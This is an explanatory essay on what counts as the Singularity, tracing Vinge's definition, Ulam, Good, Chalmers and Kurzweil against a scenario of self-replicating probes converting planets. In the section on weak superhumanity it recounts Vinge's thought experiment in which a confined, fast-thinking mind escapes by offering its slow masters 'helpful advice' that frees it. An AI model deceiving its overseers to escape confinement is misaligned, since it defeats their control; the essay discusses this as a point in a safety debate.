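# What counts as the Singularity: Vernor Vinge's definition and the spread of superintelligence through the universe

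## The question and the ideas it depends on

The Singularity is a hypothetical event, usually the moment when machines overtake human intelligence or the upheaval that follows. The name became popular through *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and other writers have since applied it to events quite unlike the one he described. Some mean a burst of technological growth. Others mean a later and much larger event, in which intelligent machines spread out from Earth and turn planets and stars into more machinery. The choice of definition affects how to judge current claims. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the Singularity. He may be right under some definitions, but he is plainly wrong under any that requires planets to be dismantled.

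A scenario makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that engineers on Earth build a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including engineering. It designs a probe that can mine an asteroid, refine the metal and build more probes, and it launches thousands of them toward nearby stars. Each probe that arrives makes copies of itself, which leave for stars further out. The factories that stay behind dismantle the local asteroids, moons and planets and turn them into computers and power plants. Including the time spent at each stop, the frontier moves outward at an average of half the speed of light. Four hundred years after the launch, it has a radius of two hundred light-years and encloses roughly a hundred thousand stars. Most of the solid matter inside it has become part of the superintelligence's hardware.

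Is that the Singularity? One answer is that the Singularity happened on Earth, before the first launch, and the sphere is only one of its consequences. Another is that the sphere is what the word ought to mean. A third is that the sphere is neither, just engineering on an enormous scale by a very capable engineer.

The speed and dates here are illustrative, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the core of the scenario as a serious forecast in his contribution to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies to Vinge. He expected a superintelligence to start "a spherical colonization wave" moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and to arrange the matter inside the wave into whatever structures its values favoured. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg argued that colonising the entire reachable universe would be relatively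 simple for a civilisation that already spanned the stars.

### What the scenario is made of

*17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reprints Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that far exceeds humans in only one of them does not qualify. Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on (a digital computer, a network of them, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it has conscious experience. Vinge's phrase is "superhuman intelligence".

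A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. The theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, so many writers call these spacecraft von Neumann probes. *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing* describes his idea as a universal constructor, a machine that reads instructions from a tape and can build anything the tape describes. If the tape describes the constructor, the machine can build a copy of itself. Von Neumann sketched five models of such a machine but worked out only the most abstract in detail, a pattern of several thousand cells on a grid where each cell changes state by fixed rules. The scheme does not require the constructor to be more intelligent than its designers.

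Engineers later proposed spacecraft based on this principle. The early designs weighed hundreds to thousands of tons and would have set up factories around gas giants and their moons. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Borgue and Hein found that all such probes were still hypothetical and that the only existing self-replicating hardware was of the self-assembling kind. Ellery is much more optimistic in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025). He considers self-replication a near-term capability that humanity may well have before it has engines fit for interstellar flight. If Ellery is right, slow travel would hold the scenario back more than the difficulty of building self-replicating probes would.

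*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible traces of alien technology, contrasts self-replicating probes with Bracewell probes, which watch or communicate. It describes self-replicating probes as the best strategy for expansion on practical and economic grounds. A civilisation would only have to build the first few at home, because those probes would make the rest from materials at their destinations.

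If probes leave in every direction, the settled region is roughly a ball, though this is an idealisation, and its moving edge is an expansion wave. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses spherical fronts to model how this expansion could overrun whole galaxies. He says the fronts can represent either an even spread in all directions or the outer envelope of a sufficiently dense programme of aimed probes.

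Mass conversion, which happens behind the frontier, is the rebuilding of ordinary matter into machinery that serves the goals of whoever controls it. The standard example is the Dyson sphere (named after the physicist Freeman Dyson), a swarm of satellites or habitats placed around a star to capture its energy. Ellery notes that building one implies mining and dismantling asteroids, moons and planets for raw material. Searches with two infrared space telescopes have found no Dyson spheres so far. Some researchers think of these swarms mainly as computers. About 25 of them met at MIT in June 2025 to discuss "Dyson Minds", artificial intelligences on a galactic scale or larger. According to *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), their premise was that life might inevitably produce such minds at least somewhere in the universe.

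Mass conversion does not have to produce computers, though. Bostrom's reply to Vinge includes a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. A galaxy converted entirely into park benches would contain hardly any thinking. Bostrom found it hard to see why anyone would build such a superintelligence, but he saw nothing implausible in the superintelligence itself.

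If the product computes as well as physics permits, it is called computronium. The word was in print by February 1990, when Science News published *Computronium* (1990), a year before the term is usually dated. When someone on an internet mailing list asked where the word came from, Leitl (1998) replied with a passage by the physicist Norman Margolus, who expected the most powerful computers of the distant future to be large crystalline arrays of identical computing elements, because identical elements are easier to control, design, build and test. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites one physical limit on storage, the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. For a one-kilogram, one-metre system, the limit is about 10⁴³ bits.

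### Singularities and horizons

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero from the positive side. From the negative side, it falls toward minus infinity. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. If someone uses 1/x to describe a real quantity, the description fails at zero, but the quantity itself may behave normally there.

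Some equations for technological growth contain a mathematical singularity at a finite date. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has therefore led people to assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. According to Sandberg's survey, hardly anyone believes that progress will literally become infinite.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has singularities of another sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted criterion for one is that spacetime contains an incomplete path. A traveller following that path would run out of spacetime after a finite period and could not continue, even in principle. The popular picture is a point of infinite density, but a singularity is hard to describe as a thing with a location,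 because location depends on the geometry of spacetime, which fails in a singularity.

Physicists disagree about what that failure means. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that, under some general assumptions about energy and causation, at least one light ray's path must be incomplete once gravitational collapse has gone far enough. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, interprets this as a theorem about models that shows the limit of what the theory can predict, and argues that singularities "are not things but a feature of the spacetime model". Many physicists agree that singularities expose a deficiency in the theory, while others hope they point to new phenomena. Romero's reading fits Vinge best, because Vinge was also describing a point at which old models stop working.

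An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, the surface from inside which no light can reach the outside universe. To a distant observer, somebody falling in seems to slow down and freeze just above that surface. The person falling notices nothing odd when crossing it, though that is the last moment at which a signal from them could get out. No local measurements, however precise, could reveal where the horizon lies. Conditions there need not be violent, either. A couple of hundred million solar masses of water, at ordinary density, would lie inside their own horizon.

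Writers on technology often conflate the singularity with the event horizon. In 1983 Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which is the singularity, but called it "impenetrable", which sounds more like the horizon. According to Danaylov, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, later placed Vinge's definition in a school of thought called "Event Horizon". Altman wrote in 2025 that the world was already past the event horizon.

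The mix-up matters because a horizon hides events without making them incalculable. General relativity still works just inside a horizon, and implies, for instance, that a flash of light emitted there will end at the singularity. Many people who borrow the horizon as a metaphor use it for a failure of prediction, which it fits poorly. It is a much better metaphor for a point of no return. The scenario reaches such a point on the day when nobody can recall the first probes any longer, and people on Earth might not notice when it happens.

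### Ulam's report

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology, which was not borrowed from black holes, is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician and a friend of von Neumann for 25 years, recalls a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam writes that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

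That one sentence is Ulam's whole report of the conversation, and it is thin evidence for anything more detailed. He gives no date and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. In December 1957 Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that the first draft had been rushed to meet a deadline, though there would be time for changes. Danaylov nevertheless attributes the sentence to von Neumann.

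"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/x grows steadily in size toward infinity as x approaches zero, but near an essential singularity a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, however small the region around the point. One page later Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. This technique cannot assign a value at an essential singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, though together they could suggest that von Neumann foresaw a point where extrapolation from the past would fail. The phrase "essential singularity" may have been only a mathematician's figure of speech.

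Ulam's sentence about his conversation with von Neumann mentions neither superintelligence nor space. Vinge quoted it in 1993 and observed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, without superhuman minds. The absence of space is curious because von Neumann spent part of his last years on the theory of automata, which led to the idea of the self-replicating probe. Ulam describes that work a few pages later but doesn't link it to the singularity. Anyone who wants "singularity" to cover self-copying machines spreading among the stars needs another source.

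### Four answers

In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) replied to critics that discussions of the idea had more often than not "spread out to things quite different". Those discussions have led to four positions on the scenario. Vinge defines the Singularity as the creation of minds greater than ours, after which our models of the future fail. By that definition, it happens on Earth, before the first probe leaves. Those who define it by accelerating growth have to ask how steeply the sphere grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth beyond the Solar System as "slow and cubic", meaning that the resources within reach increase only with the cube of the time elapsed. A third group counts the expansion and the mass conversion themselves as the Singularity, in the spirit of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1993 imagined machines at work until "coarse physical nature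 has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". The fourth position is that the term needs dividing or dropping, because Sandberg finds nine meanings for it in the literature and Bostrom regarded the question of which claims belong to its definition as "purely verbal", though worth clearing up so that people stop talking past one another.

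## Vinge's definition: greater minds and the failure of prediction

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there, he told the magazine Locus in 2001, that a machine as intelligent as a person would very soon make things very different. People would no longer supply the creative impetus, so whatever came next would be in some sense unknowable. He turned the idea into a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of Omni, a magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

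The column starts from a forecast that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. When this happens, Vinge writes, human history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world will pass "far beyond our understanding".

Vinge mentioned space just afterwards, writing that he believed the singularity already troubled a number of science fiction writers because it made "realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The word "extrapolation" suggests that he meant a limit on what writers could predict. Starships may well fly, but nobody in 1983 could work out realistically who would be aboard or what they would want. The passage could also be read to mean that there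 will be no interstellar future. On either reading, interstellar travel would come after the singularity and is not part of it.

The black hole comparison implies a more complete failure of prediction than Vinge later claimed. The Long Now Foundation explains the metaphor by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at a singularity the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down. In 1998 Vinge gave a milder explanation, saying he had wanted the word to suggest a point at which "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more elaborate one. On this account, the future beyond that point would be harder to model but not impenetrable.

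### The 1993 essay

Ten years after the column, Vinge (1993) set out the idea in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for the VISION-21 Symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored that March. In the abstract, he predicts that within thirty years people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly after. He begins the essay with the acceleration of technological progress, which he calls the central feature of the century, but he distinguishes this acceleration from the Singularity. He compares the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and says its "precise cause" is the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence.

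He saw four routes to such entities:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely a much easier route, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest design problems. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he thought that the Internet, which was advancing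 faster than anything else on his list of projects, "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". Although the greater mind in the opening scenario is a machine, a group of enhanced people would also meet Vinge's definition if their intelligence really did far exceed that of ordinary humans.

Vinge based his forecast on computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. He argued that the first three routes depended on it, and in a note to a later reprint he added that the biological route does too, indirectly. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years. So Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He was less exact two years later, when Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for Wired, offered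 him an imaginary return ticket to any time. He chose fifty years ahead, because by then either the Singularity would have happened or people would be able to explain in detail why it couldn't. Neither date is part of his definition, so a greater mind that first appeared in 2060 would still be what he meant, even though his forecast would have been wrong.

Vinge argues that the creation of greater-than-human minds would lead to runaway progress, and he bases this on a comparison between ways of solving problems. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world itself. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would have a comparable advantage over humans. Once such minds drive progress, they could also improve the design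 of minds, creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Vinge expected developments that people had put a million years away, if they expected them at all, to arrive in the next century.

Vinge's argument depends mostly on the step from fast progress to ever faster progress, which he supports mainly by saying that he sees no reason why it shouldn't happen. One plausible reason is that a designer twice as capable may find the next improvement more than twice as hard.

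Vinge took the idea of runaway machine improvement from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had described the process correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

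Vinge introduces the term "singularity" right after he describes the runaway, before he turns to von Neumann and Good. He writes that it is fair to call "this event" a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a slightly revised version of the essay, he writes "our old models", which leaves a little more room for new models.

It is not quite clear which event Vinge is calling the Singularity. A few paragraphs earlier, "this event" was the creation of greater than human intelligence, but by the time he names it he has been describing the runaway. He writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", but later, when he imagines the Singularity failing to happen, he says its essence is "the intellectual runaway". The difference is small in practice, because he expected the runaway to follow soon after the creation. It would matter only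 if somebody built a greater mind that did not go on to improve anything.

The remark about superhumanity has the better claim to be Vinge's definition, because he makes it to separate his idea from von Neumann's. Without superhumanity, he says, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In the Locus interview, Vinge said that von Neumann had also expected progress to make the situation unknowable, but that in his own view the cause was that technology "creates something that is smarter than human". Unpredictability is therefore not enough to meet his definition. If ten thousand inventions by ordinary engineers made the year 2100 impossible to foresee, the result would look much like the Singularity from a distance, but it would lack the superhuman intelligence he considered essential.

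Vinge also described signs by which people might notice the Singularity coming. Automation would take over higher and higher level jobs, until there was true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In 1998 he added that the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. All of these signs could be checked from Earth. The event itself would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

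Vinge offers only an analogy, the rise of humankind, for what happens a month or two later, or a day or two. He does name the period, writing "We will be in the Post-Human era", and the name covers whatever greater minds go on to do.

### Empires behind the wall

Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, had felt the first concrete impact of the Singularity, as "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their most extravagant fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. He writes that galactic empires might once have seemed a post-human domain, but that now, "sadly, even interplanetary ones are."

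The remark is about whether greater minds or space empires come first. A galactic empire takes so much technology and time that any civilisation capable of one would presumably have produced greater minds along the way. A realistic story about it would need characters that no human author could write. Settling the nearer planets once seemed to be a job for people much like the ones who went to the Moon, with better equipment, and novelists wrote many stories about them. But by 1993 Vinge expected greater minds within a few decades, probably before anybody built a civilisation across several planets, so human authors could no longer write realistically about that setting either. Vinge was a working novelist, and his "sadly" expresses regret at losing this material.

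In this passage, Vinge treats space empires as part of what the barrier hides, so they can hardly be the barrier. Also, if the Singularity consisted of expansion through space, the barrier could not have moved closer while the empires stayed as far off as ever.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge's distinction between two kinds of greater mind came out of a dispute about safety. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are a prisoner in your own house, with limited access to outside data, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Over a few years of your time, you would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. A year of your thinking would take about half a minute of theirs,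 so they would have a couple of minutes to see through you.

He called this fast-thinking kind weak superhumanity. It is a mind of roughly human design that runs much faster, and he guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years of thought.

Strong superhumanity is a better mind, not just a faster one. Vinge asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give a dog's mind any human insight if it ran at very high speed. The result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Vinge admits that strong superhumanity is hard to describe, but he thinks the best guesses about the world after the Singularity will come from thinking about it. He says most speculation assumes the weak kind.

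Vinge's own guesses were about identity. Strongly superhuman entities would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of ego, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. He calls these "essential features of strong superhumanity and the Singularity", and they are about as close as he comes to describing what follows the Singularity. He sets no condition on how much territory such minds occupy.

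Either kind of mind could probably launch the probes in the opening scenario. Engineers of merely human ability, with tens of thousands of years of thinking time, would have a good chance of designing a self-replicating spacecraft. Weak superhumanity also seems to be enough for Vinge's purposes. In 1998 he wrote that uploads (human minds copied into computers) would be only weakly superhuman if they were simply run faster, but that to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist". The Singularity would be less mysterious in that case, because a speeded-up human presumably still has human motives, which people have long practice at guessing.

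### Two claims

By the mid-1990s Vinge had begun to stress how little he was claiming. When Kelly said that a singularity is the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite, and asked what that meant for a culture, Vinge replied, "All sorts of apocalyptic visions are floating around, but mine is very narrow." He claimed only that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, then soon afterwards they would make, or cause to be made, machines smarter than any human.

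The economist Robin Hanson tried to hold people to that narrow version. He thought that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 he and the commentators held an open discussion on the Extropians email list. Good, who had supplied the idea of the runaway, and Moravec, who had supplied much of the hardware forecast, were invited but did not comment.

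In his replies, Vinge reduces the idea to two claims: that the creation of superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Strictly, these are forecasts rather than a definition, but they show what he was prepared to drop. He leaves out any rate of growth, any particular kind of technology, and space. He also weakens the claim about prediction. In 1983 he described the barrier as impenetrable, and in the interview with Kelly he called things beyond it "completely unknowable", whereas "less understandable" is a matter of degree. Several commentators had attacked unknowability, and he conceded part of their case.

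Benford objected that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. In an equation for runaway growth, such a term acts like friction and keeps the quantity finite. Vinge agreed that his version of a singularity did not imply that anything became infinite. He told another commentator that the name's false suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness, and that he was open to a different name.

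Vinge expected the change to be extremely fast. Bostrom, who called very rapid change "verticality", wondered whether it belonged in the definition along with superintelligence and unpredictability. Vinge considered it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he inferred it mostly by analogy with past progress. Computers could already run some simulations faster than brains could, and he thought the resulting speedup would look vertical to humans.

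He also hoped to be wrong about it, since a slow transition would be much safer. During the open discussion he sorted futures into three groups: no Singularity, or none that anybody could recognise; a hard takeoff, which is fast; and a soft takeoff, which is slow. He didn't specify how long either takeoff would take. On 15 September he ranked a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity second. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) describes a soft takeoff as a transition that lasts years, perhaps with "the exact beginning and end points a matter of debate". His classification counts a soft takeoff as a Singularity, so speed cannot be part of the definition.

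Hanson, who organised the exchange, found all this exasperating. He had hoped to examine an argument for explosive change, but concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when there were superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would be, but they were not part of his concept. Hanson's summary is a fair statement of Vinge's definition.

Vinge allowed that the barrier depends on the observer. A person who became greater than human would have better reason to call it a horizon, he wrote, and might adapt to the change easily. He still preferred "singularity" because the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee (or a goldfish) and a human, and because "horizon" suggests that the same person exists before and after. He doubted that this would be so, just as few people would describe a child as an enhanced zygote.

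Vinge refused to commit himself about what the world would be like after the Singularity. He wrote that, given the two claims, the form of the post-human environment is "not at all specified or restricted". He still liked to speculate about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. In one reply he wondered whether superintelligences would prefer the surface of a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a collapsed star, because higher data rates are possible there. At the end of the replies he attached a 1996 essay with a more developed scenario, set on a single planet. It describes a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that join together to work on very complex problems and break up into smaller minds when that is more efficient. His models for this were business corporations and bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that the losers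 of a competition often contribute to later solutions.

He warned that his scenarios were not consistent with one another, so neither of these should count as a prediction. Still, he regarded both as possible worlds after the Singularity, and they share little besides the greater minds.

### A future without it

Vinge considered how he might be wrong, and in 1993 his main doubt was about the brain's computing power. At a workshop held by the Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. Vinge wrote that, if they were right, the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work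 needed to continue it. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". The period would probably look like a golden age, even though progress would end.

By 1998 Vinge was more worried about software. He proposed a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what the software can do, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in their use. He did not assert that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of how effective software is. He suggested that if engineers began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way. If they went on with ordinary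 software engineering, he would bet that the mock law would hold.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, is about the second possibility. Vinge begins by defining the Singularity. He thinks it plausible that before very long people will "create (or become)" beings who outdo humans at every kind of intellectual and creative work. He says we can no more imagine what happens after that than a flatworm can imagine opera. This definition is clearer than his 1993 wording because the Singularity is now plainly the creation of these beings, and the unimaginable events come after it. With the flatworm comparison, he also returns to the strong language about prediction that he had softened nine years earlier.

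Without the Singularity, the next few decades become the "Age of Failed Dreams", and in 2040 elderly enthusiasts are still waiting for it. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, and they have to be abandoned. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can exploit them, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Data storage keeps improving for longer because its structures are simple and regular. People end up with extraordinarily good entertainment and some very large databases, but without the software to use the data properly.

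He had used the same contrast two years earlier. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) presents the Singularity as one of several scenarios for computer hardware, the one where exponential growth continues "at least long enough to create our post-human successors". If growth only has to achieve that, it could stop the year after those successors exist without undoing the Singularity.

The 2007 talk has three scenarios for the longer run. In one, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns and may end civilisation. In another, a smaller population enjoys a long and peaceful golden age. In the third, which Vinge feared was much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought the best hope of surviving was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. The stars are within reach over tens of thousands of years, even at relatively low speeds,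 and he imagined dozens, hundreds or thousands of separate human histories sharing their experience by radio.

In this talk, people settle other stars in a future that Vinge defines by the absence of the Singularity. The settlers are humans who don't turn planets into computers, so this differs from the opening scenario, but it does mean that he didn't think interstellar settlement was sufficient for a Singularity. He adds that space settlement would probably be important if the Singularity did happen, "but embedded in inconceivabilities".

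One remark in Vinge's talk seems hard to reconcile with his definition. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that by the far end of the golden age, 20,000 or 50,000 years from now, the species would become something greater "Even without the Singularity". If creating or becoming greater minds is enough for a Singularity, this change should also count as one, though a very late one. Perhaps he assumed that a Singularity had to come soon, or so suddenly that people could not predict what follows. This question doesn't affect the opening scenario, where the greater mind is a new machine rather than the product of slow change over thousands of years.

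### When the Singularity happens in the opening scenario

The scenario has two early milestones, the day the engineers switch the superintelligence on and the day the first probes leave. Vinge wrote that progress would become much more rapid when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Switching the machine on may not be enough to meet that condition. If it sat idle, or if its makers shut it down after an hour, a greater mind would have existed without driving any progress. The probe, however, is the machine's own design, so the superintelligence has taken over at least one branch of engineering before the first launch. The Singularity therefore comes before the first departure, whether the takeoff was hard or soft. After a soft takeoff, historians might disagree about the year, but all the candidates would be years before the launch.

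By Vinge's definition, the Singularity would still have happened if the superintelligence had cancelled the launch and spent four centuries on mathematics, or if it had filled its two hundred light-years with park benches instead of computers. But if engineers no more intelligent than today's had sent out simple self-copying machines that consumed the same planets, Vinge would have had to say that there was no Singularity. He had accepted Bostrom's point that even nanotechnology would not produce one without superintelligence.

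In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge limits his use of "Singularity" to "one particular form of progress and the consequences of that progress". By "consequences" he more likely meant the loss of understanding, the second of his two claims, than the expansion. The sphere of converted matter is certainly a consequence, but so is everything else the superintelligence ever does, and if the term covered all of that, it would no longer pick out a point at which models fail. Vinge also already called the time after the Singularity the Post-Human era. A probe launched at the Singularity that reaches a new star three hundred years later arrives in that era.

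## Definitions based on accelerating growth

Vinge expected greater minds to cause very rapid change, but he left that change out of his definition. Other writers base their definitions on it. They treat the Singularity as a feature of a growth process, so anyone with good enough data could tell whether it has started. They differ over what is growing. I. J. Good and the philosopher David Chalmers wrote about intelligence that improves itself, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil writes about the pace of technological change in general.

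### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, and he offered a theory of how the brain represents meaning and memories. The argument that made the paper famous takes only a few lines. It has four steps:

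1. Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the activities at which it far surpasses people.
3. It could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 1 was a large assumption in 1965. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good himself considered machines faster and more accurate than people, but people more imaginative. Step 2 is hard to dispute, although building a machine also takes factories and experiments, which thought can't replace.

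Step 3 is stronger than it looks. The people who built the first ultraintelligent machine presumably made it as good as they could, so a designer who far surpasses them should be able to improve it. The step could still fail if the builders were already near the limits of what is possible. It could also fail if they had succeeded by luck or by a training method that nobody understood, because greater design skill might then help little.

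Good claimed too much in step 4, where he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The second machine might be 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and so on. Every machine would then design a better one, as Good said, but none would be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion needs improvements that stay large and keep coming quickly, and Good gives no reason there to expect either.

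### Chalmers's reconstruction

In 2010 Chalmers rewrote the argument so that critics could see which part they were rejecting. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that is as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. His premises are roughly these:

1. There will be AI before long.
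2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, so a superintelligence that arrived in 2250, forty years after the first AI+, would fit the argument. Chalmers made the argument more plausible by dropping most of the requirement for speed.

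Philosophers have mostly attacked the first premise. Hubert Dreyfus held that human skill depends on a bodily feel for situations that no set of rules can capture, and Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians have insights no computation could produce. John Searle argued instead that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them, however good its answers. Chalmers could accept this without giving up his argument, which is about what machines can do, so a superintelligence with no inner life would still count.

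The second premise depends on how people build AI. Chalmers thought that most methods would be extendible, meaning that builders could develop the same method further to get better AI. He allowed one exception, which was copying a brain neuron by neuron. Engineers who made a human-level machine this way, without understanding what they copied, might not know how to improve it, though they could run it faster.

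Chalmers's third premise depends on a further assumption, which he called a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's step 4 lacked this assumption. The computer scientist François Chollet denied the thesis in 2017. He argued that science already improves itself, since its results lead to better tools and more scientists, yet it advances at a fairly steady pace because the remaining problems get harder. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had made a similar argument in 2011. He described a "complexity brake", in which every advance in understanding the brain reveals how much more specialised knowledge the next advance will need.

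Chalmers took the core sense of "singularity" to be an intelligence explosion of Good's kind, whether or not anything became infinite. In the opening scenario, this definition gives almost the same answer as Vinge's. The explosion would be the process that turned an early machine into a superintelligence, and it would be over, or at least far along, when the first probe left. The answers would differ if the engineers had built the superintelligence in one go and it had never improved itself, which would be a Singularity by Vinge's definition but not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

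### Kurzweil's period of rapid change

Kurzweil defines the Singularity in the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which The Kurzweil Library has published as *The Six Epochs*. He calls it "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. A period lasts for some time, unlike the moment when a greater mind first exists. The definition also doesn't mention machines that outthink people, although Kurzweil expects them. He also expects people to merge with their technology, so that afterwards nobody could distinguish human from machine.

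He bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He claims that evolution speeds up because each stage uses the products of the one before, and that technology continues the pattern. He estimates that the rate at which people change their basic technical approaches doubles every decade. He says that all the progress of the twentieth century would take about twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, and that the progress of the twenty-first would take about twenty thousand.

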